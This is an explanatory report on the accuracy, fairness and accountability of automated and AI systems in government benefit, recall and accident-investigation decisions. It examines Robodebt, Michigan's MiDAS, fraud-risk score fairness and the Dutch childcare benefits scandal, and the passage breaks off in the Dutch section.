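# Reliability and accountability of AI in government decisions on benefits, recalls and accident investigation

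## What do agencies decide here, and what part does AI play?

Government agencies routinely weigh large amounts of evidence against a legal or technical standard. They decide whether a person qualifies for a disability pension, whether a run of complaints points to a defective car part, and why an aircraft crashed. Agencies have used software for this work for decades and are now adding artificial intelligence. This raises the questions of whether the systems are accurate and fair enough for the job, and whether the people affected can learn the reasons for a decision, contest it and find out who is accountable for it. Researchers, courts and auditors have studied benefit systems closely, often after serious failures. They have published much less on recalls and accident investigation, so conclusions about those two fields are more tentative.

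### Three kinds of decision

A benefit decision determines what one person is entitled to. An official or a program compares facts about the applicant, such as income, work record or medical condition, with the conditions in the law, and grants, refuses, reduces or stops a payment. In the United States, the Social Security Administration pays two kinds of disability benefits to 16 million people, according to Fortune (2026). Social Security Disability Insurance, for people who worked long enough to qualify, averages about $1,634 a month in 2026. Supplemental Security Income, for disabled or elderly people with low incomes, pays at most $994 a month.

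A wrong refusal can be very serious for someone with no other income. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025), a study of state and local offices, reports warnings from practitioners and researchers that a wrongful denial can be a matter of life and death. An appeal may correct the mistake, but the average processing time for a disability hearing was 266 days in the fiscal year to April 2026, according to the Social Security Administration (SSA). At the average disability insurance payment, that delays roughly $14,000, and the applicant has already waited for the original decision. Paying someone who does not qualify costs public money, and can hurt the recipient if the agency later demands the money back.

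Mistakes like this can happen without AI. Shorey retells a case from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which Indiana replaced face-to-face interviews for Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes) and food assistance with online forms and a call centre. Inexperienced staff could not evaluate the complex calls or index millions of pages of documents, and denials rose by 50 percent.

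In recall monitoring, agency staff look for patterns across many reports, any one of which may be vague or mistaken. Agencies such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which covers household goods, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which covers vehicles, collect complaints, injury reports and data from manufacturers. If a pattern appears real, the agency can open an investigation and press the firm to recall the product, or use its legal powers to force a recall. A false alarm loses the firm money, damages its reputation and uses up investigators' time, while a missed pattern leaves a dangerous product in homes or on the road. Accountability also differs from benefits decisions, because a refused claimant gets a letter but nobody notifies the owners of a product that the agency failed to investigate.

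The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause, its formal finding of why the accident happened, and recommends changes, but it does not decide payments or penalties. The board cannot regulate equipment or operators or start enforcement action, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). It separately hears appeals from pilots and mariners over their certificates. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021), which collects the rules of US agencies, classes the investigations as fact-finding proceedings that have no adverse parties and are not held to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Firms whose products or staff were involved may supply technical experts, but not lawyers or people who represent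 insurers. Other federal agencies may help, but they may not take part in determining the probable cause. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, likewise makes prevention the sole objective of an air accident investigation, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*.

Errors still matter here, even though nobody loses a pension or pays a fine, because a wrong probable cause directs the remedy at the wrong part, procedure or firm and leaves the real hazard in service. The board's findings also have a wide reach. By September 2025, it had issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients, according to the NTSB request.

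### Kinds of system and the roles they play

People use "AI" loosely for three different technologies. The first, a fixed-rule system, applies rules written by people and learns nothing from data. A simple one might refuse every application that reports income above a limit. Many researchers would not call this AI, but this report includes it because agencies have automated decisions this way the longest.

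A risk score is a number used to rank cases by how likely they are to involve fraud, error or danger. Developers usually start from past cases whose outcome the agency knows. They use a statistical model to find which combinations of features went along with a bad outcome, then score each new case by how closely it resembles the past cases that turned out badly. The agency picks a cut-off and flags the cases above it for investigation or different treatment. Because the score is an estimate based on resemblance to other cases, it is not evidence that a particular claimant did anything wrong.

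Language models are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarise and write it. Unlike older tools, they can process material such as a doctor's letter, a consumer's account of a fire or an interview with a witness without anyone first turning it into columns of data.

How much a mistake matters depends at least as much on the system's role as on the technology. A system may make the decision itself, so that its output takes effect without an official's judgment, as when software stops a payment. It may recommend an outcome, which an official then accepts or rejects. It may flag cases for attention and leave the outcome open, or summarise a file for the person who will decide.

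These roles are less separate in practice than on paper. A fraud score serves as a flag if an investigator then examines the case with an open mind. If the agency suspends payment whenever the score is high, the score determines the outcome, at least for the time being. Similarly, an official who reads only an AI summary cannot weigh a medical finding that the model left out. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the systems with the largest effects on people are often one part of a larger human process, and that it "can be really hard to tell" whether the AI is the main basis for the result. It is much easier to establish whether AI is part of the process at all.

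### What a flag is worth

A false positive is a case that the system flags although nothing is wrong with it, and a false negative is a case with a problem that the system misses. How many of each an agency gets depends on the quality of the tool and on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that have a problem.

Suppose an agency runs a tool over 100,000 claims, 2% of which are wrong. The tool flags 90% of the wrong claims and only 5% of the correct ones.

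| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The tool raises 6,700 flags, and 1,800 of them are right. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore about 27%. Nearly three out of four people under suspicion have a correct claim. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them still produces more flags than catching most of the wrong ones.

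In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of wrong claims that the tool flags and *f* the share of correct claims that it flags, then

precision = (*b* × *s*) / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

With the numbers above, precision is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. The same tool's precision would be 67% if 10% of claims were wrong, but about 3.5%, or one good flag in 29, if only 0.2% were wrong. A tool that does well on a test set full of known fraud can therefore do poorly on ordinary claims, where fraud is rarer. The same arithmetic applies to searching product complaints for rare, serious defects.

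It also explains how a vendor could advertise that this tool sorts 94.9% of claims correctly, a critic could say that 73% of its flags are wrong, and both could be telling the truth. The vendor's figure is less informative, because a tool that never flagged anything would sort 98% of these claims correctly.

Whether a precision of 27% is acceptable depends on what the agency does with a flag. If a flag only prompts an official to reread the file, the agency has narrowed its search from 100,000 claims to 6,700 and still catches most of the errors, though 4,900 people face some delay for no reason. If a flag stops the money, those 4,900 people lose income. The 200 wrong claims that the tool misses also matter, and in a search for dangerous products such misses might be the worst part of the result.

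### Reliability and accountability

Reliability here includes accuracy, consistency and performance on unusual cases. Accuracy is the share of right answers, preferably with the two kinds of error reported separately. Consistency means that two claims with the same relevant facts get the same result, and so does one claim processed twice. Fixed-rule systems are very consistent, but a system can be perfectly consistent and wrong every time. Claimants with a rare illness or an irregular work history barely affect an average, so a system can score well overall and still regularly get their cases wrong. This problem is acute in accident investigation, because the accidents that most need explaining are often unlike earlier ones.

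A decision is accountable when the person affected can get the reasons for it, there is a workable way to correct it, and an identifiable official or body answers for it. These conditions depend on one another. A claimant who does not know why the agency refused the claim can hardly argue against the refusal, and an appeal achieves little if the official hearing it cannot find out what the AI system did.

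Machine-learning systems make it harder for agencies to give reasons for their decisions. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) contrasts them with an ordinary database query, whose logic an administrator can trace step by step after an unexpected result. When an AI system suggests refusing a benefit or investigating a person, staff may be unable to explain the output or even reproduce it. Still, traceable logic helps only if someone traces it and the claimant can see the result.

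### Why agencies want AI

Backlogs are the most obvious reason. SSA had 852,875 initial disability claims pending in April 2026, down from about 1.25 million in April 2024, and a first decision took 195 days on average. Over roughly the same period, the agency's full-time permanent staff fell by 15%, to 48,430. The pending total alone does not show how much of the drop in claims came from faster work and how much from other causes, such as fewer applications. On appeal, the number of pending disability hearings rose by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research institute (CBPP, 2026).

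Delay can also harm claimants, so a slow but careful human process is not automatically the safer choice. This is the best argument for trying AI on claims. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, reports that 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a disability decision. The essay harshly criticises the Trump administration's use of AI, but it argues that preliminary document review by AI could speed up eligibility decisions. AI's role in that review would be to summarise or flag.

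Staff shortages also push agencies towards automation. In November 2023 state and local governments had twice as many vacancies as hires, Shorey notes, and Idaho's head of human resources was looking for ways to enrol people in benefits with fewer workers. Shorey doubts that automation saves as much labour as its sellers promise, because part of the work moves to applicants, who must type in their own data and scan their own documents. At the federal level, Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after the cuts. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let AI agents run unattended only with minimal privileges and good risk management. He was talking about IT tools, not benefit claims, but his remark suggests that the shortages that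 make AI attractive also leave fewer people to check it.

Accident investigators also have too many past cases to read through when they look for a precedent. The transportation board has investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents in the United States, and each year it takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases and supports some 450 foreign ones. It had 416 employees in September 2025, down from 445 in the previous fiscal year, according to the NTSB request. Product-safety staff have a similar difficulty with consumer complaints.

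### How much AI the US government uses

The best available count of federal agencies' AI uses is an annual inventory that the White House Office of Management and Budget compiles from agencies' own reports. It lists 3,611 uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the growth since 2024 at 105%, while Brookings put it at 69%. Both used the same 2025 total but different 2024 figures. Government Executive used 1,757, and the Brookings percentage implies a little over 2,100, probably from a later and fuller version of the 2024 inventory.

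Some of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, with no major change in what it did. Excluding NASA, the government still added about 1,000 uses. Generative AI, which includes language models, accounts for part of the longer trend. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit office, GAO, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

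Agencies classed 445 of the 3,611 entries as high-impact, the federal category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, services or safety. Government Executive reports that 215 of these are at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department lists 367 uses in all, ranging from clinical tools to systems that help process benefits (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*). Brookings counted 17 uses at the Social Security Administration that support services and benefit processing, about half of that agency's list.

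Not all entries in the inventory are working systems, either. FedScoop reports that about 9% of the listed uses have already ended, and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number deployed or piloted at 1,818, roughly half. An entry might be a trial with a dozen staff or a tool used on a million claims, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people AI affects.

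In other respects the inventory undercounts AI use. It leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and, according to Brookings, AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting programme. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report off-the-shelf commercial products in bulk, separately from individual uses. Agencies may also disclose fewer uses than they have. The FBI publicly listed 50, but its chief AI officer told a conference audience that there were 139, according to the Revolving Door Project's *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (2026), a newsletter from an advocacy group hostile to the administration.

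For benefit claimants, the inventory's largest gap is that it covers only federal agencies, while state offices assess applications for programmes such as food assistance. Figures for state and local government are old and hard to reconcile. In an October 2023 survey that Shorey cites, mayors' answers suggested that 2 percent of cities were using AI. In another survey less than a year later, more than half of senior federal, state and local government workers said they used it regularly. The surveys covered different groups, and use was growing fast, but Shorey suggests that the results also differed because staff had begun using AI in their daily tasks without their employers formally deciding to adopt it.

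## How did fixed-rule systems accuse so many benefit claimants wrongly?

Two of the best-documented failures of automated benefit systems are Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, and the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which issued findings of unemployment fraud without staff involvement from October 2013 to August 2015. Both used fixed rules rather than machine learning. The public inquiry into Robodebt, a Royal Commission, called its automation "a system of business rules" and "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about how accurately a modern model would judge a claim, but better evidence about what happens when an agency acts on a computer's output without checking it. A more capable model would fix only some of the faults.

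### How averaging created false debts

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, which recipients report fortnightly, but employers report to the tax office what they paid each worker over a year or some other period. The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, had long compared the two sets of figures. Before Robodebt, an officer investigated a mismatch by reading the file, contacting the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, requiring the employer to provide pay details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

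Robodebt replaced most of this work with income averaging. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department divided a person's annual employment income evenly among the fortnights of the year and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department asked for evidence that the person had not under-reported. Anyone who did not provide it received a demand for repayment.

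Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. They earn A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent hidden income while on benefit | – | A$1,000 |

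The person truthfully reported no income while on benefit, but the calculation makes it look as though they hid A$1,000 a fortnight. The size of the false debt depends on the benefit's rules. Under a simplified rule that cuts the payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the department would calculate an overpayment of A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in all. Robodebt also routinely added a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to about A$6,078.

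Averaging works for people who earn the same amount all year but fails when earnings vary, as they do for many people who move on and off benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that it also works poorly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The result also depended on the employer's paperwork, since the system often averaged earnings over the employment period the employer had stated. In the example, exact dates would have given an average of A$2,000 over the 13 fortnights worked and no debt, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year.

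The department had evidence of the problem before launch. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95% differed, according to a government summary of the Royal Commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The method therefore rarely produced the right figure, although people whose debts were miscalculated may still have owed some money.

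### An unlawful rule and a reversed burden of proof

The Social Security Act required the department to work out entitlement from a person's actual fortnightly income. Averaging was lawful if other evidence supported the result, such as the recipient confirming that their pay had been steady. Robodebt relied on averaging without such evidence.

In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy and legislation, advised that debts calculated by averaging income might not be consistent with the law. A February 2015 brief to Scott Morrison, then social services minister, noted the advice that the plan would need new legislation. By March the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March 2015. The government expected the wider package to save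 A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure.

The department previously had to find evidence of a debt, but now recipients had to disprove one, sometimes for a job they had held five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business and others were unhelpful. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. Some recipients logged on and confirmed that the employer's annual total was correct. The department did not warn them that it would then average that total and bill them. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

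By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The department reported that about 80% of its initial letters in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics read this as a 20% error rate, but the true rate was probably far higher, because the 80% included debts that averaging had created, whether or not they were correct.

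### Ignored warnings and tribunal rulings

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told colleagues and managers in early 2016 that the process missed information that staff needed to calculate a debt properly. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By December news outlets were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister about averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Ministers defended it and insisted that the method had not changed.

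The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017. Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over while falsely claiming that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April the Ombudsman reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers and officials later cited this report against their critics.

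Individual claimants had more success at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed federal decisions. On 8 March 2017, a tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt, and other members set aside debts on similar grounds. The department did not appeal. It corrected the successful claimant's debt but kept averaging everyone else's income, although the law required it to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. Appeals therefore helped only the minority of claimants who had the knowledge and confidence to bring them.

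In a draft opinion in August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz also found the practice unlawful, but Social Services never had the opinion finalized. Litigation in the Federal Court finally ended the scheme. In the first case, the department recalculated the applicant's debt at zero, hoping to end the proceedings before a judge could rule on averaging. It also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. The government conceded the second case, and on 19 November 2019 a minister announced that the department would stop raising debts on averaged data alone.

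### Refunds, settlements and consequences for officials

The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,100 each, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them by cutting current benefits, intercepting tax refunds or taking money from bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, lost A$11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026). The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after the department had claimed debts from them. Officials who recalculated cases with proper evidence found that some of the A$1.763 billion was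 owed, but the government had no legal basis for claiming it as it did.

In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. The first class-action settlement, which the court approved in June 2021, added about A$112 million. The Royal Commission later made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully, or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were, and that they knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The parties signed a second settlement in September 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026.

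The government will pay up to A$548.5 million under that settlement, on top of the earlier A$112 million. The total includes A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. Of the compensation, A$35 million goes to the company that helped to fund the litigation. Most people the government collected money from can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750. Those who repaid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show some loss. Anyone with a larger claim can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Beach expects the last individual payments by July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

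The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 people have registered and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. That total is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements. If it was calculated that way, much of the reported cost is money the government was never entitled to.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which reported in July, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice about legislation had apparently changed, and that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Its 57 recommendations included a clear route to review of automated decisions, publication of the rules behind them, and a body to audit them.

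The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which had to decide only whether their conduct in specific events was corrupt under its own statute. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison and Campbell. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions in its hearings are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission had found that 12 current and former officials breached the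 public service's code of conduct. The other investigations that the Royal Commission recommended are also complete, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*.

### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan introduced MiDAS to make its unemployment agency more efficient, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Australia's system produced debts, usually with a 10% penalty, but MiDAS went further and issued findings of fraud, which imply that the claimant meant to deceive.

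Accusations often arose when a claimant's reported income for a week differed from the employer's records. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time job paid every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she actually earned each week. If she had earned $300 one week and $100 the next, for example, she would have reported $200 for each week, so both weekly figures would have been wrong even though the total was correct. MiDAS issued a fraud finding without human review. Martin took a year and a half to overturn it and did not learn the details of the accusation until the end.

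The agency also used its own version of averaging, spreading the wages an employer reported for a quarter evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks and then lost the job would have quarterly wages of $6,500, or $500 for each of the 13 weeks. They would therefore appear to have worked during the eight weeks when they truthfully claimed to be unemployed.

Once the system had flagged a case, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. In a related lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described claimants' allegations that the questionnaire was multiple-choice and did not explain why they were suspected. The claimants also alleged that it often went to an online account that the person had stopped checking after leaving unemployment benefits, and that anyone who did not answer within ten days was automatically found to have committed fraud.

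State law set the penalty at 400% of the disputed amount, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could owe $8,000 in penalties as well as the $2,000. Many also lost the chance to appeal. Michigan's auditor found in 2016 that people accused in 2014 had been unable to appeal in time because the agency had not given them proper notice, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

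### What the 93% error rate counts

The 93% error rate that news reports often give for MiDAS is sound, but it covers only the cases that the computer decided alone. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state reviewed the 22,427 with no staff involvement and found that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The state then began reviewing about 28,000 more in which staff had played some part, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results up to May 2017.

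| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement (to May 2017) | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Both groups | 36,881 | 27,837 | 75% |

The state reversed 93% of the computer-only fraud findings, so the precision of those findings was about 7%. The 93% applies only to these findings, not to all the unemployment claims that MiDAS handled. The total number of people with findings of any kind was about 40,000, and by May 2017 the agency had confirmed 7,582 of the cases with staff involvement. The University of Michigan's Ford School and others are therefore incorrect in saying that the system falsely accused 40,000 people.

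A reversal does not always prove innocence, either. In the second group, the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, so some of these people may have been overpaid. But an agency should have evidence before it accuses someone of fraud. The auditor also reported that only 8% of fraud findings were upheld on appeal, but this figure is less informative than the review because people with good cases are more likely to appeal.

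### The Bauserman case

In 2015 Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency in state court for taking their money, including tax refunds, without proper notice or a hearing. The agency argued that they had sued too late and could not claim damages. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in July 2022, when it held that people could seek money from the state for this kind of violation of the Michigan constitution. That autumn the state agreed to pay $20 million, slightly more than it had wrongly claimed from the people in the suit. By August 2024 they had waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

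The agency had already started other refunds by August 2017, when it was returning more than $20.8 million to people whose fraud findings it had reversed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It had stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Bridge Michigan reports that a new head of its parent department reassigned the agency's director in early 2017, and that the state later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS.

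### Which faults would a better model cure?

The false accusations had four separate causes: agencies applied a wrong rule, matched data badly, treated claimants' silence as guilt, and removed staff checks.

A learning system could probably estimate fortnightly earnings better than simple division does, for example by recognising patterns of seasonal or casual work. But the estimate would still be inferred from other people's records, and would probably face the Solicitor-General's objection that averaged figures cannot prove what one person earned in one fortnight. Both agencies needed pay records for the weeks in question. The US Department of Labor eventually disallowed quarterly averaging in Michigan, where employers were often slow to provide weekly figures even when the state agency asked.

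Bad data matching is the fault that better software is most likely to fix. Robodebt sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name across two sets of records. It also deleted some income that people had already declared and mishandled certain allowances. MiDAS worked through cases going back to 2007, and according to a 2014 report quoted in Government Technology, converting old data made such cases more complicated. Modern matching tools can recognise variant names, and a language model could read a payslip. Some repairs do not need AI. For example, comparing Martin's income over two weeks instead of one would probably have cleared her.

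About 60% of people in Robodebt's 2015 pilot did not respond. Some letters went to old addresses, and some recipients did not understand what they had to do. A better model would flag fewer innocent people, but a missing reply would still not be evidence of a debt. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 people with a precision of 27%, as in the earlier example, and 60% of the 730 innocent ones do not answer. Treating silence as guilt then produces 438 false debts. With a much better tool, at 67% precision, there would still be 198. The agency could avoid those by requiring evidence before it raises a debt, whatever tool it uses.

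The business case for Robodebt included removing staff checks, because the savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. At the scheme's peak, the department sent as many letters in a week as the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a whistleblower reported in January 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, but someone would still need to check its results.

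Restoring staff did not solve the problem either. In 2017 the Australian government added a manual step before averaging, but the unlawful debts continued for more than two years. In Michigan, employees applied the same faulty rule as the computer. That rule, quarterly averaging, accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, or about a third of all the cases reviewed in that group.

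## Can fraud-risk scores be fair to claimants?

Robodebt and MiDAS applied the same faulty rules to everyone. A risk score, by contrast, can put some groups of claimants under suspicion more often than others without good reason, even if nobody designed it to. Agencies can measure this, but they first have to decide what equal treatment means, and several sensible definitions are incompatible. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK and the Netherlands. In the Netherlands, a score played a part in a national scandal, and Amsterdam later tried hard to build a fair one.

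### How training carries bias into a score

Developers train a risk score on past claims labelled, for example, "fraud" or "no fraud". The labels record what investigators concluded, so the score estimates how likely an investigator is to judge a claim fraudulent. This estimate is close to the likelihood of fraud only if the past investigations were thorough and even-handed.

Selective investigation can distort the score even if every investigator reaches the right answer. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong in each of two groups of 10,000, but officials check a random 20% of the first group and a random 5% of the second. They find 100 wrong claims in the first group and 25 in the second. If developers count unchecked claims as correct, the first group will look four times as risky. Training only on checked claims avoids this mistake, but officials rarely choose claims at random. If they check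 one group on weaker suspicion, a smaller share of those checks will find wrong claims, and the score will be too low for that group. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict.

The labels used to train a score may be poor. Amsterdam trained a score called Smart Check to predict whether a welfare application was "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. Caseworkers may have applied it more readily to foreigners, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that has investigated such systems in five European countries. More than half of the training cases had the label, while the city's staff ordinarily flagged only about 7% of cases.

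Leaving nationality, sex and ethnicity out of the data may not make a score fair, because other features can stand in for them. Lighthouse Reports found that an algorithm in Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients partly on clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Fluency in Dutch is plainly a stand-in for migration. The city said it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that examining the model's categories, and their history in Dutch welfare policy, could have exposed the bias before launch. That is convincing for a feature as crude as language skills, but subtler stand-ins may show up only when someone compares results by group.

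### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose an agency uses a score to flag claims from two groups of 10,000 claimants. 10% of claims are wrong in group A and 5% in group B. In each group, the score flags 60% of the wrong claims, and half of the claims it flags are wrong.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,000 | 500 |
| Wrong claims flagged | 600 | 300 |
| Correct claims flagged | 600 | 300 |
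| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 6.7% | 3.2% |

The agency can truthfully say that a flag means the same thing in both groups and that the score is equally good at catching wrong claims. An honest claimant in group A can just as truthfully complain of running twice the risk of a false accusation. Neither has made a mistake. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of wrong claims that the score flags and *p* its precision, the share of correct claims that it flags, known as the false positive rate, is

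*f* = *s* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

With *s* and *p* equal in both groups, *f* depends only on the base rate, so it must differ whenever the base rates do.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, derived this relation in a 2017 paper on scores that predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a closely related theorem in 2016 for scores expressed as probabilities. People often call these results the impossibility theorem of fairness. They don't apply if the groups have equal base rates or the score makes no errors, but an agency can't count on either.

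The agency could instead require equal false positive rates. If the score flagged 5% of the correct claims in each group and still caught 60% of the wrong ones, it would wrongly flag 450 people in group A and 475 in group B. Precision would then be 57% in group A but 39% in group B, so a flag on someone in group B would be weaker evidence of a wrong claim.

Which measure should come first depends on how a flag affects claimants. When a flag brings home visits or stops a payment, equalising the risk to honest people seems more important. When it takes them an hour and some paperwork, the difference between 6.7% and 3.2% is easier to accept. The theorem also assumes the base rates are known, but an agency usually estimates them from its own investigations. Group A's apparent 10% could therefore partly reflect the selective checking that biased the score.

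### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare allowances, used a self-learning risk score from 2013 to pick applications for manual checks. For part of that time, the score directly used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as one of its indicators.

In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the administration had broken privacy law. It had kept records of the second nationalities of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens long after it should have deleted them. It had also used nationality in the risk score and in its search for organised fraud, and the authority called both practices discriminatory. The authority fined the administration €2.75 million in December 2021. By then the government had resigned over the administration's false accusations of fraud against tens of thousands of families.

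Lighthouse Reports gives the algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal. The algorithm selected many of the families who were checked, and its use of nationality was indefensible, but much of the financial ruin came from what happened after a check. Under the administration's reading of the law, parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs could lose the whole year's allowance. A family with €10,000 of allowance and €500 of undocumented costs might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. The administration also refused ordinary payment plans to parents it judged, often on little evidence, to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed lawmakers, officials and judges.

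An anti-fraud team suspected certain childminding agencies and stopped the allowances of their clients as a group, regardless of each family's risk score.

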